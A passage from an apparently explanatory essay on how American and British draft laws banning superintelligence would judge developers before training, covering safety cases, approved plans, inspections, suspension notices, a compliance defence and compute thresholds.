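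A regulator could challenge any of the four steps. For example, the methods may not be the same, or the company may have registered only its successful forecasts. The fourth step is the strongest because it does not depend on a correct forecast. It also means the regulator is approving a training run whose outcome nobody knows, relying on the company's promise to stop.

A safety case can become a formality. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case had been completed only the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared it had widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway", and so missed the danger. A developer writing a safety case before training would not yet have a model to study, whereas the Nimrod had been flying for more than 30 years.

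### Permission in America, precautions in Britain

The American bill would have a regulator review such arguments in advance, through the pre-development plans that Roll Call describes. The published accounts do not specify what a plan must contain, so the new department would presumably decide whether to require a forecast, a safety case or something simpler.

If a developer submits a plan before training, a prosecutor has to prove that the developer broke the plan. If a company promised to filter certain data and stop training at a score of 172, its records will show whether it did. Reviewers of gain-of-function experiments already judge plans this way, though much less money is at stake.

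The British draft has no equivalent of a charter or an approved plan. A developer can start work without asking anyone, but it cannot get an official answer about whether the work is lawful. Ministers would prescribe precautions that apply to everyone. Besides filtering, these must include measures to stop training from rewarding precursor skills, and steps to manage other abilities that could carry over into those skills. The burden has to be proportionate to the risk, so a small company making a translation model should have less to do than a company training a general-purpose coding agent.

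Checking these precautions would be easier than testing a model. Clause 25 would allow inspections to find out whether a company "is likely to comply", and inspectors could look at training data, software and records before a run began. They could search the data for hacking manuals, or read the code that awards points in reinforcement learning. However, one ground for an inspection is that a company has "monitoring obligations under section 13", and that section is about precautions and does not mention monitoring. Unless Parliament corrected this drafting error, a company could argue that inspectors needed reasonable grounds to suspect an offence.

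Clause 26 of the draft would let a minister stop work before any offence had taken place. To issue a suspension notice, the minister would have to reasonably believe that a person is breaking the law or is likely to, and that continuing would create a material risk of contributing to superintelligence. The notice could order a company to halt a training run or switch off its chips. The draft sets no maximum length for a suspension notice, whereas an emergency direction under clause 29 lapses after six months unless the minister renews it. The draft also doesn't provide for an appeal, so a company that thought the minister was wrong would probably have to seek judicial review.

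The draft relies on self-reporting to deal with models that unexpectedly exceed the limit. The scheme would help only developers that had taken prescribed measures, which gives companies a good reason to take them. The most important question is whether a developer that reports promptly is safe from prosecution or only gets a lighter sentence, and the draft leaves that to the regulations.

### Should following the procedure be a full defence?

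Under the British draft, a developer that took every required precaution could still be guilty, and the court would also consider any extra precautions it took. A careful company would therefore do more than the regulations required, but it wouldn't know how much more was enough.

British bribery law is more lenient towards companies. Under the Bribery Act 2010, a company commits an offence if someone acting for it pays a bribe to win it business. But the company has a full defence if it can show that it had "adequate procedures" to prevent bribery, though the person who paid the bribe is still guilty.

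There is a strong case for a similar defence in a capability ban. Nobody can reliably predict what a large training run will produce, so a developer that took every required step but still exceeded the limit has acted as a reasonable person would. A defence would also encourage openness, because companies would stop writing down their forecasts if an honest estimate of a 2% risk could later help to convict them.

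Opponents of a full defence can point to companies that meet the letter of a rule while ignoring a danger they know about. Ministers must review their assessment of the required precautions at least every six months, and in six months METR's time horizons more than triple at the current rate. A developer will often know about a new risk well before the regulations cover it. If following the regulations were a full defence, the developer could carry on until the minister updated them.

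A legislature could meet most of this objection by attaching conditions to the defence. A developer would have to follow an approved plan, give the regulator every test result, and stop when the model reached the agreed score or the developer learned of a risk that the plan had not covered. The defence would cover creating the model but not continuing to train, use or sell it after the bad result. A developer that hid a forecast would lose the defence altogether.

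American courts already give some protection to people who rely on official advice. In *Raley v. Ohio* (1959), a state commission had told witnesses that they could refuse to answer its questions, and Ohio then convicted them for refusing. The US Supreme Court threw out convictions obtained this way. A company could make a similar argument if the Justice Department prosecuted it for following an approved plan. English law has no general defence of relying on official advice, although a judge can stop a prosecution that would abuse the court's process. Britain would therefore need to write the defence into the Act.

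### Why bans fall back on compute

All of these methods require officials to evaluate a prediction, which they may not have the staff or the science to do. Counting operations is much simpler. The American bill defines the superintelligence it bans by what it can do, but Stan reports that the bill's pause applies to any system trained with 10^25 operations or more. Until the new department had set its rules, a developer could not get permission for a run that large, however good its forecast was.

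The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for more than two decades, makes the same choice in a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, aims to prevent superintelligence itself, but the main limits in the treaty are on computing power. It would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations and post-training above 10^23, and would have governments monitor runs above 10^22. It would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence, partly because better methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given ability.

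ControlAI's draft relies less on compute. Ministers would have to list computing power as a precursor resource, and any supplier that suspected a customer of using it for an offence under the Act would have to tell the Home Secretary. No amount of computing power would be illegal in itself, so a British developer's legal position would depend almost entirely on its precautions and on how its model turned out.

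A compute threshold is also a forecast, which the legislature makes once for every developer, that models below the threshold will be safe enough. A drafter could use curves like those of Zhang and colleagues to choose the number. If a legislature wanted to allow scores of up to 54% on difficult mathematics, their estimate would put the threshold at about 10^24 operations. But mathematics was the subject in which newer models kept scoring above the curve, so that threshold would soon have been too high.

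By using compute as the trigger, the sponsors concede that they cannot yet identify a dangerous model before training. The pause would stop large models that would have been harmless, including ones for the medical research that Casar wants to protect. Its supporters can reasonably answer that a delayed medicine is a smaller loss than an uncontrollable system, and that a company can at least tell in advance whether a training run is legal.

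Some developers would still face the original problem even with the trigger. A company that trained a specialised hacking model with 10^23 operations would be well below the threshold for the American pause, and under the treaty it would face monitoring rather than a ban. But if the model displayed a precursor characteristic, the company would have broken the American law despite the low operation count.
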